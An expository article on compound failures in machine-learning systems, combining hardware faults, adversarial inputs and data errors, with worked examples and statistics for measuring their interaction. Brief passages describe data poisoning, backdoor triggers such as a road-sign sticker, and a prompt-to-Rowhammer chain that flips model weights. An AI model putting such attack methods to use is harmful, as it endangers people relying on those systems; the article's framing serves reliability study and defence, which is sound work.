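# Compound failures in machine-learning systems: hardware faults, adversarial inputs and data errors in combination

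## Hardware faults, adversarial inputs and data errors, and how they meet

A compound failure in a machine-learning system is one to which two or more faults of different kinds contribute, such as a memory chip that corrupts a number and a picture that someone has altered to mislead the system. Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. It can go wrong because of hardware faults, which are physical malfunctions of the machine that runs it; adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause errors; or data errors, which are wrong, missing or corrupted records or labels. Each has a large literature, but few experiments combine two of them, and fewer combine all three.

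Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products, until the network reaches an answer. During training, a computer runs many examples through the network, compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs, normally with the weights fixed. According to *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021), training usually takes place in large data centres, while inference often takes place on small devices such as a car's computer or a wearable medical monitor. A fault during training can therefore show up much later, on a different machine.

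### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same definition of failure for AI and applies it both to a service that nobody can reach and to one that returns meaningless text. Despite its name, a "data error" is a fault in these terms because it is a cause.

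A hypothetical road-sign classifier scores a photograph of a stop sign 3.2 for "stop" and 2.6 for "speed limit", and chooses the higher score. The right answer leads by a margin of 0.6. For this photograph, one weight of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 2.0 and so contributes 1.0 to the speed-limit score. The weight is stored as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 for the fraction, which sets the finer digits. If a particle of cosmic radiation hits the memory and flips one of these bits, the hit is the fault and the resulting wrong weight is the error. Whether the error leads to a failure depends partly on which bit flipped.

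| Bit that flips | Weight becomes | "Speed limit" score ("stop" has 3.2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 2.6 | Stop |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 | 3.1 | Stop, with a margin of only 0.1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 0.6 | Stop, with a wider margin than before |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 3.6 | Speed limit |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | infinite (too large to represent) | Speed limit |

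Three of the five flips do no visible harm, and one of them moves the score away from the wrong answer. An error can also disappear before it affects the score. Some memory carries an error-correcting code, extra bits from which the hardware reconstructs the original value, though *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study from Amazon, points out that such codes and checks do not cover every block of the hardware. The operator may reload the model before the model uses the weight. If the signal that the weight multiplies is zero for this photograph, the product is zero whatever the weight has become. Many networks also set negative sums to zero, or pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a corrupted number that is negative or small goes no further.

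Engineers call this disappearance of an error masking. Avižienis and his co-authors attribute it to the system's structure, meaning any redundancy in it, intended or not, and to its behaviour, since the system may never need the corrupted part or may overwrite it first. In a neural network, masking therefore depends on the input. The particle hit lasts an instant, but the wrong weight stays in memory until somebody reloads the model. Each new photograph produces a different signal and margin, so a flipped bit that was harmless for a thousand photographs can change the result for the next one.

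The chain continues past the classifier. The wrong label is a failure of the classifier and, according to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault for the component that receives it. Braking software that receives the label "speed limit" may still reject it because its map shows a stop sign at that corner. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering language-model training after hardware problems, sorts the chain's possible outcomes into no effect, silent data corruption, and visible failures such as crashes.

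Many real defects have more complicated effects than a single flipped bit, which is the easiest case to follow. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on more than three million simulator hours of tests that simulated faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most machine-learning arithmetic. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped more than one. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number", the marker a computer stores when a calculation has no valid answer.

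### The three kinds of fault

Hardware faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault, like the particle hit above, happens once and leaves the circuit undamaged. An intermittent fault comes and goes. For example, an ageing circuit may deliver its result too late only when the chip runs hot. A permanent fault, such as a memory cell that always reads 1, remains until someone replaces or bypasses the part. Published studies use these terms more loosely. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of GPU faults during language-model training, describes permanent defects with intermittent effects, because the flaw is always present in the silicon but produces wrong results only under certain workloads, temperatures or voltages. Meta's account of its AI hardware (2025) classes load-dependent faults as "transient errors". Readers comparing two studies therefore have to check what each one actually injected,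 especially since most earlier work on deep learning injected only transient faults, according to *LLM-PRISM*.

Many hardware faults are easy to notice because the machine crashes or hangs. With silent data corruption, it does neither. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, define it by the outcome, in which the program ends normally, with no sign of an error, but its outputs differ from those of an error-free run. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, apply the term earlier, when hardware computes incorrectly without an explicit failure signal. The second definition suits training, where a wrong sum may go unnoticed for weeks before there is any finished output to compare.

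Estimates of how common silent corruption is depend heavily on what is counted. Companies that run large fleets count devices. At Google, Mitra and his co-authors estimate that about 1,000 chips in every million have manufacturing defects that cause silent corruption, with a range from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms. Meta likewise gives about one fault per thousand devices, against one per million for the bit flips that radiation causes. Even a chip known to be defective is right nearly all the time. Google's known defective processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours (roughly fifty days). *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, counts computations instead and puts silent corruption at one in every 1,000 to 10,000. That cannot be right as a general rate, because a processor that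 performs a billion operations a second would make at least 100,000 mistakes every second.

These figures count only what the companies caught, and Mitra and colleagues call theirs a lower bound. The true rate may be impossible to measure. According to a post on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, measuring the rate of something silent is a contradiction in terms, and the relative importance of its many root causes varies over time and from place to place.

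An adversarial input can make a network fail even when the machine has no defect. The attacker starts from an input x that the network f classifies correctly and searches for a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). The change can be no larger than a limit ε, which is meant to keep it hard to notice. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of noise added to an X-ray image that changes the prediction from a normal scan to an abnormal one. Shafique and colleagues add a term to the condition for noise in the physical surroundings, since outside the laboratory the attacker's change is combined with the effects of fog, glare or a poor camera.

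Data errors can be accidental or deliberate, and they can enter in training or in use. An annotator who labels a stop sign as a speed limit adds label noise to the training set. Among the errors that enter in use, Yu and colleagues list text in the wrong encoding, a number where the program expects a word, and missing values. Deliberately planted errors are called data poisoning. Siva Kumar and his co-authors recount an experiment in which researchers added malicious records, at a rate of 8%, to a medical dataset used to predict doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. This changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning in which the network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Yu and colleagues also count drift, the gradual change of the world away from the training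 examples, as a data fault. However, a drifted record is accurate, so drift is better treated separately from data errors in the strict sense.

### Four ways in which faults meet

The literature suggests four routes by which one fault can alter the effect of another. These routes classify mechanisms, and the examples below are arguments about what can happen. Measuring how often each route matters requires experiments that apply both faults at once.

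A hardware fault and an adversarial input may act on the same computation. In the road-sign example, a flip of the first fraction bit raises the wrong score to 3.1, which is still below 3.2. Suppose an attacker's alteration, working through other weights, adds 0.3. On a healthy machine, this raises the wrong score to only 2.9, and the car still reads the sign correctly. Together, the flip and the alteration raise it to 3.4, and the car reads a speed limit. The interaction is the joint harm minus the sum of the separate harms, which is one here if each wrong answer counts as one unit of harm. A hardware fault can also undo an attack. An alteration that adds 0.7 would fool the healthy network, but if the sign bit had flipped, the same alteration would have raised the wrong score to only 1.3.

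One fault may leave a hidden weakness that the other exposes later. Wrong labels in training can move the boundary between two classes closer to some ordinary pictures. The network still classifies those pictures correctly, but a much smaller alteration is now enough to make it misclassify them. Avižienis and his co-authors call such a weakness a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that enables an external one to do harm. The weakness can also be in the hardware. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, outline a sequence in which a crafted prompt exploits a bug in a software library, the bug makes the machine read the same memory rows repeatedly, and the resulting electrical disturbance, known as Rowhammer, flips bits in neighbouring rows that hold the model's weights. Because the order of events matters in these cases, a test that applies both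 faults at the same moment could miss the effect.

One fault may also disable the check that would have caught the other, as when a corrupted weight in a filter lets through an adversarial picture it would otherwise have stopped. Meta warns that silent corruption during inference can bypass policies on privacy or integrity. A hardware fault can also make a check fail on valid data. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a faulty processor at Facebook that sometimes returned a size of zero for valid files, which made the file-size check go wrong and left rows missing from a database. That incident had a single cause, so it was not a compound failure, but it shows that a hardware fault can cause a data error by making a check go wrong.

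Finally, a defence against one fault may increase sensitivity to another. Pruning, the removal of neurons that contribute little, is a known defence against backdoors, because a backdoor can rely on neurons that clean inputs hardly use. Those neurons may also absorb random bit flips without harm, so removing them would make a flip more likely to hit a weight that matters. This argument is plausible but needs testing. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies random hardware faults in networks that are both pruned and resistant to adversarial inputs.

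Why two faults coincide is a separate question from the four routes. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults, which have different causes, from related faults, which share one. A heatwave is a shared cause if it makes a roadside computer miscalculate and its camera produce noisy pictures. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these two faults would underestimate how often they occur together.

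### Why the combinations go untested

Reliability engineers look for hardware faults, security researchers for attacks, and data teams for errors in records. In 2004, Avižienis and his co-authors wrote that the dependability and security communities had followed "distinct, but convergent paths". Convergence has been slow in machine learning. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues found separate taxonomies for intentional and unintentional failures and put them in one document, but kept them as two lists. Shafique and colleagues cover both kinds of failure in one survey, divided by whether an attacker is present. Banerjee and colleagues observed in 2024 that research often examines algorithms, software and hardware in isolation. Their remedy combines attacks across those layers but does not cover accidents.

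The three fields measure failure in ways that cannot be combined directly. Hardware engineers count defective parts per million and wrong outputs per billion hours. Security studies usually report the accuracy that remains when an attacker may change the input by at most ε. Data-quality studies vary the share of bad records and report the loss of accuracy. The methods differ as well as the units, since a radiation study averages over random bit flips while an attack study searches for the worst case. Knowing that 1,000 chips per million are defective and that a network keeps 60% accuracy under attack is therefore not enough to work out how a defective chip would affect that network under attack.

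Routine tests also examine only one kind of problem at a time. Engineers inject bit flips while the network classifies clean pictures, and security teams send altered pictures to a network on sound hardware. The road-sign classifier would pass both tests, because the wrong answer would score 3.1 in the first and 2.9 in the second, against 3.2 for the right answer. Only a test that combines the bit flip with the altered picture would reveal the failure, in which the wrong answer scores 3.4.

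## Measuring whether a combination is worse than its parts

Saying that two faults are "worse together" can mean either of two things. The weaker claim is that the combination does more harm than either fault alone. This is nearly always true, because a second fault usually adds some wrong answers to those the first caused. The stronger claim is that the combination does more harm than the sum of the two separate harms. Only then does testing each fault separately and adding the results underestimate the damage.

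Ecologists ran into this confusion when they studied how pollution, heat and other stressors combine. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* (2015) contrasts two reviews of such experiments that defined synergy differently. One counted any combination whose effect was greater than expected from the single exposures, without specifying how to calculate the expected effect, and reported synergy in over half of its studies. The other compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects and reported synergy in only a third. The reviews covered different experiments, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

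### The four-cell test

To test the stronger claim, a researcher measures the accuracy of the same model under four conditions. For a hardware fault and an attack, these are:

| | Clean input | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|
| Sound hardware | A00 | A01 |
| Hardware fault | A10 | A11 |

The hardware fault alone costs A00 − A10, the attack alone costs A00 − A01, and the two together cost A00 − A11. The interaction I is therefore:

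I = (A00 − A11) − (A00 − A10) − (A00 − A01) = A10 + A01 − A00 − A11

The faults amplify each other if I is positive and partly cancel if it is negative. The same calculation applies to any other pair of faults, such as label noise and a bit flip.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains that epidemiologists use the same formula for the joint effect of two risks on a disease. They apply it to the rate of illness, which corresponds to a model's error rate. Because the error rate is one minus the accuracy, the error-rate and accuracy versions give the same number. The sign convention differs between fields. The formula in *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions* (Burgess, Jackson and Murrell, 2022) subtracts in the opposite order, so if the outcome is accuracy, a positive result means that the faults cancel.

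Calculating I requires all four cells. Even with all four, finding that an attack significantly lowers accuracy on the faulty machine but not on the sound one does not show that the fault made the attack worse. The two effects may differ by very little, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it. Researchers sometimes draw this conclusion anyway, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists it among the bad inferences that make interaction studies seem to succeed.

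Unlike epidemiologists, who can observe each person only as a smoker or a non-smoker, machine-learning researchers can run the same picture under all four conditions and count the pictures that fail only when both faults are present. Suppose a network with neither fault classifies 1,000 pictures correctly. The hardware fault alone breaks 100 of them and the attack alone breaks 80, with 30 pictures in both groups, so 150 pictures fail under at least one fault. If all of these still fail when the faults coincide, and 30 more fail only then, the joint loss is 180. This equals the sum of the separate losses, so I is zero, even though 30 of the pictures that failed would have passed both separate tests. An interaction of zero therefore does not rule out compound failures, and a careful study reports the number of such pictures along with I.

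### What to expect from faults that do not interact

Simple addition counts the 30 pictures in both groups twice. The usual alternative is the multiplicative baseline, which predicts that accuracy under both faults will be A10 × A01 / A00. If one fault leaves the network with 80% of its right answers, the other leaves it with 90%, and the two affect pictures independently, then the network should keep 72% of its right answers under both.

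When each fault alone lowers accuracy, the multiplicative baseline always predicts a higher joint accuracy than the additive baseline. The difference is (A00 − A10)(A00 − A01) / A00, which is the overlap expected by chance. Independent faults therefore produce a slightly negative I. A combination with a positive I is worse than both baselines predict.

Each baseline carries an assumption about which cases are vulnerable. Dey and Koops (2021) explain these assumptions for animals in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, and the same reasoning applies to pictures. The additive baseline assumes that the two faults cause errors on mostly different pictures. The multiplicative baseline assumes that vulnerability to one fault is independent of vulnerability to the other. A third baseline, dominance, assumes that both faults cause errors on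 the same pictures, so the combination is only as bad as the worse of the two. For a classifier, the errors seem likely to overlap more than they would by chance, since almost any fault can cause an error on a picture with a narrow margin. If so, even the multiplicative baseline overestimates the harm from faults that do not interact, and a combination that matches it may still involve some amplification.

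The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Dey and Koops simulated 250,000 combinations of stressors and compared the predictions of five baselines, including these three. The highest and lowest predicted death rates typically differed by 44 percentage points. When they reanalysed 121 real experiments, 54% of the observed joint effects fell between the highest and lowest predictions, so a researcher could have called many of them either amplifying or cancelling, depending on the baseline.

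The additive scale suits decisions about where to direct effort. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both, so the additive interaction is clearly positive, at about 3 percentage points. Removing asbestos prevents far more cases among smokers, because it lowers their risk by 3.55 points, against 0.56 for non-smokers. Ratios obscure this difference. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by about 6 but a smoker's by less than 5, which looks as if the two exposures partly cancel. An operator who can protect only some machines faces the same kind of choice and needs to know how many failures each option would prevent.

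Multiplication is a better way to test whether the faults influence each other or merely coincide, particularly when each does a lot of damage. Burgess and colleagues report an argument for preferring it when outcomes have a natural limit, as survival does, and accuracy has such limits too. VanderWeele and Knol advise reporting both the additive and multiplicative scales in most cases. Their ratios compare rates of illness, however, so the machine-learning equivalent would be to multiply error rates, which is a different calculation from multiplying accuracies.

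An interaction can exist on one scale and not on another. In the road-sign example, the flipped bit alone reduced the margin by 0.5, the attacker's alteration alone reduced it by 0.3, and the two together reduced it by 0.8, which is their sum, so the scores show no interaction. The answer does show one, because only the combined reduction exceeds the original margin of 0.6 and makes the answer wrong. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call such scale-dependent interactions "removable" in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. The passenger in the car has good reason to care about the wrong answer, but an engineer who wants to know whether the flipped bit made the attack itself stronger should look at the margin, which shows that it did not.

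A crossover is the exception, because no change of scale can remove it. For example, a hardware fault might lower accuracy on clean images but raise it on attacked ones.

### A worked example

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, by Manali Dangarikar and Cory Merkel, gives results for all four cells: no fault or attack, a hardware fault alone, an attack alone, and both together. The experiment is very small. Its network has three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image, and a final layer that classifies the image as one of ten digits. The images are handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection that is easy for modern networks.

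The researchers trained the network on ordinary pictures for ten passes through the data, then for five more on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial pictures. They made pruned versions by removing the 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of weights closest to zero and retraining the rest. They then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero, up to 80%, to simulate "stuck-at-zero" hardware faults in neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are loosely modelled on nerve cells. These faults are far more extensive than a single flipped bit. The same fault percentage also affects fewer weights in a more heavily pruned network. Zeroing 40% of the remaining weights affects 40% of the original network if it was not pruned, but only 8% if pruning had already removed 80%.

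The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters a picture in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. Here it took 40 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated everything five times with new random starting weights and published the average and standard deviation of each accuracy. They did not calculate I, but it follows from their averages. For the unpruned network with 40% of its weights stuck at zero:

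I = 70.41 + 91.17 − 98.35 − 60.47 = 2.76 percentage points

The next table gives the same calculation for every level of pruning, with accuracies as percentages. The last column is the standard error of I, which measures how far an average over five runs is likely to be from the true value. It is calculated on the assumption that the random variation is independent across the four cells.

| Pruning | No fault (A00) | 40% weight faults (A10) | PGD attack (A01) | Both (A11) | I | Standard error of I |
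|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35 | 70.41 | 91.17 | 60.47 | 2.76 | 19.2 |
| 20% | 98.35 | 80.89 | 92.25 | 71.07 | 3.72 | 7.8 |
| 40% | 98.32 | 93.60 | 91.26 | 81.07 | 5.47 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 98.39 | 89.10 | 92.32 | 78.95 | 4.08 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 98.33 | 72.36 | 89.59 | 54.82 | 8.80 | 11.0 |

All five interactions are positive, so the faults appear to amplify each other. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the picture in a single step, gives five more positive values, between 5.6 and 8.4. The ten values are not independent, because both attacks share the same clean-picture results and the pruned networks may descend from the same five original ones.

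The variation between runs is the bigger problem. For the unpruned network with faults, the standard deviation was 31 points on clean pictures and almost 30 on attacked ones. With only five runs, the uncertainty in I is about seven times as large as I, and the data are compatible with anything from strong cancelling to strong amplification. The largest interaction, 8.80, is smaller than its standard error. The network with 40% pruning comes closest to a detectable effect, but a 95% confidence interval that allows for the small number of runs extends from just below zero to about 11. That result is also the most favourable of the five. Dangarikar and Merkel describe their trends as directional patterns rather than precisely measured effects.

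The standard errors may be too large. A set of stuck weights that ruins the network's accuracy on clean images will probably ruin it on attacked images too, so A10 and A11 should rise and fall together from run to run. Much of the variation would then cancel out in the difference between them. Calculating how much would require the accuracies of the individual runs, not just the published averages and standard deviations.

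The unpruned network also shows how strongly the verdict can depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Predicted accuracy with both faults | Observed accuracy (60.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 70.41 | 9.94 points lower |
| Multiplied accuracies | 65.27 | 4.80 points lower |
| Added losses | 63.23 | 2.76 points lower |
| Multiplied odds of a wrong answer | 29.19 | 31.28 points higher |

The odds in the last row are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses this baseline by default. A researcher who fitted one to these four averages and looked only at the sign of the interaction would conclude that the faults strongly cancel. The sound network makes so few mistakes that each fault multiplies its odds of error by a large factor, and the product of the two factors predicts much higher odds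 than those observed. Relatedly, Domingue et al. (2022) warn that a model can produce spurious interactions when its statistical assumptions do not fit the outcome.

### When accuracy has nowhere left to fall

With 80% of the weights stuck at zero, the sign of I changes. For the unpruned network:

I = 11.80 + 91.17 − 98.35 − 11.33 = −6.71 percentage points

The four pruned versions give similar values, from −5.8 to −8.0. These negative values make severe hardware damage look protective against attack because the additive baseline predicts too low an accuracy. The faults alone had already reduced accuracy to 11.80%, and a network that gives the same answer to every picture still gets about one digit in ten right. The additive baseline subtracts another 7 points for the attack and predicts 4.62%, but the attack can't lower accuracy that far when the network barely responds to its input. The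 apparent protection disappears with the multiplicative baseline, which predicts 10.94%, close to the 11.33% observed.

This is a floor effect. Ecologists meet it when adding the effects of stressors predicts a negative growth rate, and *Reconciling Variability in Multiple Stressor Effects Using Environmental Performance Curves* (2025) replaces such predictions with zero to avoid a bias towards finding that stressors cancel each other out. For a ten-way classifier that has stopped responding to its input, the equivalent floor is about 10% accuracy. Raising the predicted accuracy from 4.62% to 10% shrinks the interaction from −6.71 to −1.33. The floor differs between networks, because an attack on a working but undefended network can push its accuracy well below chance.

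Correcting the prediction only partly helps, because a test at the floor can measure little. It is better to choose faults and attacks mild enough that their summed losses leave accuracy well above the floor. But if they are so mild that neither does visible damage alone, almost any joint failure will produce a positive I. A safety engineer may want to find such failures, though they are weak evidence that one fault strengthens the other. Testing each fault at several severities shows whether the sign of I holds across the range or changes only near a limit.

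### How many runs an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because its estimate combines the random variation of four averages instead of two. In a balanced experiment, its standard error is twice that of a main effect, which is the effect of one factor averaged over both states of the other. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the ratio of its size to its standard error is a quarter as large, so the sample must be 4² = 16 times as big to measure it equally well. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives this rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

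That figure needs adjusting for fault tests, because researchers usually measure the harm of a hardware fault on clean pictures only, rather than averaging over clean and attacked ones. The standard error of the interaction is then only about 1.4 times that of the fault's harm, and detecting an interaction half the size of that harm takes 8 times as many runs. Both figures assume equal variation in all four cells, but in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment, accuracy varied by at most 1.6 points without faults and by about 30 points for the unpruned network with faults. Five runs are plenty for the fault-free network, so nearly all the extra runs should go to the faulty one.

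To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level of significance, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of runs n therefore depends on the smallest interaction worth detecting, Δ, and on s, the standard deviation of I from one run to the next:

n = (2.8 × s / Δ)²

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an interaction of 5 points and already knows the accuracy of the sound network precisely. If the researcher draws separate fault patterns for the clean and attacked pictures, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 points across patterns in each case, s is about 42 and the test needs roughly 565 patterns per cell. Testing each pattern on both clean and attacked pictures needs far fewer patterns. If this reduces s to 10 points, which would require a correlation of about 0.94 between the two accuracies, 32 patterns are enough. The value of 10 is an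 assumption that a short pilot study should replace with a measured value.

In ecology, Burgess and colleagues similarly found that tests with fewer than six replicates per condition can detect only very large departures from addition. With four replicates, an interaction has to be about twice the typical standard deviation within a condition to be detected, which would be more than 40 points for the unpruned network above. The researchers suspect that most ecological experiments need 20 or more replicates per condition, but stress that the right number depends on the smallest interaction that matters.

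Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. In Gelman's example, an experiment has only a 10% chance of detecting a real interaction. When the result is significant, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only a large overestimate can reach significance. If only the significant results from five-run experiments were published, compound failures would therefore look much more severe than they are.

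Adding test pictures does not solve the problem. The standard MNIST test set has 10,000 pictures, and at that size the choice of pictures contributes at most half a percentage point to the standard error of an accuracy. The variation comes from which weights fail and from how training turned out. Dangarikar and Merkel started every run from new random weights, so their standard deviations combine both sources. To study one network, a researcher can keep it fixed and inject many fault patterns without retraining. A conclusion about all networks trained the same way requires testing several of them, each with its own set of fault patterns.

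Averages can also hide the most important outcome. Four runs with an accuracy of 84% and one with 15% would have almost exactly the mean and standard deviation published for the unpruned network with 40% faults. Whether the real runs looked like this is unknown, but if they did, none had an accuracy near the 70% average. It would then be more useful to measure how often a fault pattern makes the network collapse, and whether an attack makes that more likely.

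### What counts as harm

Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally, but some are more dangerous than others. A self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a taxi will probably still brake, while one that mistakes it for an albatross may not. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) gave this example in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, where they asked whether hardware faults cause more dangerous mistakes than a network makes without them. They put people, vehicles, large animals and large structures in a critical group, and things such as household objects and small animals in a non-critical group. A mistake was safety-critical if the network took something in the critical group for something non-critical, or for a different kind of critical object, such as a boy for a car. Taking a flower for a boy did not count, because it would only make the car overcautious.

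The researchers tested 30 networks, flipping one random bit in the output of one layer each time a network classified a picture. They write in their introduction that around 5% of ordinary misclassifications are safety-critical, compared with up to 40% of those caused by hardware faults. Their detailed results show a smaller contrast. On CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 categories, about 20% of ordinary mistakes were critical, compared with an average of 37% of fault-induced ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the figures were under 10% and 26%. They explain that a network without faults tends to confuse similar things, while a flipped bit can change the answer to any category. With bits flipped, one network classified a tank as a keyboard, a clock, a trout and an apple.

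These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, and hardware faults produced few wrong answers. On ImageNet, only 1% to 4% of the injected faults changed the network's answer. If 26% of those changes were critical, roughly 0.3% to 1% of faults led to a critical mistake. Without faults, the networks misclassified 20% to 30% of the pictures. The researchers report that the critical share was 4.1 times higher for faults, so about 6% of ordinary mistakes were critical, or between 1.3% and 1.9% of all pictures. Even if a bit flipped for every picture, these faults would add fewer critical mistakes than the network already makes. The case for protecting the hardware is therefore weaker than it seems from comparing 5% with 40%.

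Laskar and colleagues compared the two sources of error but did not measure an interaction between them. They came close by injecting faults both on pictures the network had classified correctly and on pictures it had misclassified. The proportion of faults that had no effect on the answer was nearly the same in both groups. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it was 98.33% in both.

For pictures the network had already misclassified, however, the study compared the answer after the fault with the network's original answer instead of the true label. One network mistook a limousine for a minibus, and one of the eleven faults that changed this answer changed it to "limousine". The study counted that as a corrupted result, although the fault had corrected a mistake. A four-cell test has to compare every answer with the true label, or it will record some faults that cancel an existing error as harmful.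 It should also divide the number of critical mistakes by the total number of pictures in the cell, because the number of wrong answers differs between cells.

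## Accidental hardware faults together with adversarial inputs

Few experiments expose the same network to both accidental hardware faults and adversarial inputs. Dangarikar and Merkel did so, but their estimates varied too much between runs to show whether the faults and adversarial inputs amplify each other. Most of the remaining evidence is less direct and comes from studies that altered weights on purpose, measured faults without an attack, or attacked chips that calculate imprecisely by design.

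### How a fault and an attack share a margin

A classifier with a single score can show the mechanism. It has four inputs x, each equal to 0.3, and four weights w, each equal to 1. Its score is w·x − 0.7 = 0.5. The classifier is right when the score is positive and wrong when it is negative, so the margin is also 0.5.

| Condition | Calculation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, no attack | 4 × 0.3 − 0.7 | 0.5 | Right |
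| Attack lowers every input by 0.1 | 4 × 0.2 − 0.7 | 0.1 | Right |
| One weight stuck at zero | 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 | 0.2 | Right |
| Both | 3 × 0.2 − 0.7 | −0.1 | Wrong |

The attack alone lowers the score by 0.4, and the stuck weight alone lowers it by 0.3. Together they lower it by 0.6 rather than 0.7, because the attack can't work through an input that the network now multiplies by zero. The fault and the attack therefore partly cancel in their effect on the score, but they amplify each other in their effect on the answer, as in the road-sign example, because only the combined loss is larger than the margin.

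More generally, if a fault changes the weights by Δ and an attack changes the inputs by δ, the score changes by:

(w + Δ)·(x + δ) − w·x = w·δ + Δ·x + Δ·δ

Here w·δ is the effect of the attack alone (−0.4), Δ·x is the effect of the fault alone (−0.3), and Δ·δ is their interaction in the score (+0.1), which partly offsets the other two. The sign of the interaction depends on the fault. If a weight is stuck at zero, the attacker can no longer change the score through that weight's input. A fault that enlarges a weight makes changes to its input more effective. For example, if a bit flip doubles a weight that counts against the right answer, it lowers the score and also doubles the effect of any change the attacker makes to that input. An attacker who could choose the bit would look for such a weight, whereas an accidental fault hits one only by chance.

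Whether I is positive for a whole set of test pictures depends on how the margins are distributed. Suppose every picture loses 0.4 to the attack, 0.3 to the fault and 0.6 to both. Pictures with margins between 0.4 and 0.6 fail only under the combination, and each adds one to the count of excess failures. Pictures with margins below 0.3 fail under either one alone, so simple addition counts them twice, and each subtracts one. All other pictures contribute nothing. Therefore:

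I = (share of pictures with margins from 0.4 to 0.6) − (share with margins below 0.3)

*I* tends to be positive for a good network classifying easy pictures, because few of its margins are narrow, and negative for a network that already struggles, because many are. Severe faults also lower *I*, because they cause most pictures to be misclassified even without adversarial inputs, as in Dangarikar and Merkel's most heavily damaged networks. In a real network the losses differ from picture to picture, so the formula can suggest the sign of *I* but not predict its size.

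Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, carried out a similar calculation for networks with many layers. They assumed that no input value changes by more than ε_x and no weight in one hidden layer by more than ε_w, and derived an upper limit on the change in the margin:

B × [ε_w × S + ε_x × A × (W + d × ε_w)]

S is the total size of the signals entering the altered layer, and d is their number. W is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron in that layer. A and B measure how much the earlier and later layers can magnify a change. When ε_x is zero, the formula reduces to the bound for weight changes alone in a companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021).

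The product d × ε_w × ε_x corresponds to the interaction Δ·δ. Because the formula is a worst-case limit, it always counts this term as harmful. The same reasoning would give a limit of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 on the four-input classifier's loss, although the actual loss is 0.6. The limit can guarantee that a picture with a large enough margin is safe, but it can't show whether a fault and an attack amplify each other or cancel.

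### Does adversarial training lower fault tolerance?

Adversarial training protects the margin against altered inputs but could make it more vulnerable to faults. Suppose the four inputs are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. With all weights at 1, the score is again 0.5. An attack of 0.1 per input reduces the score to 0.1, and losing any one weight instead leaves at least 0.1. Now suppose training discards the two weak inputs and raises the other two weights to 1.5. The score is still 0.5, and the same attack leaves 0.2. But if either of the two remaining weights sticks at zero, the score falls to −0.1. The network resists attacks better because it relies on fewer, stronger signals, but this also makes losing one of them more damaging.

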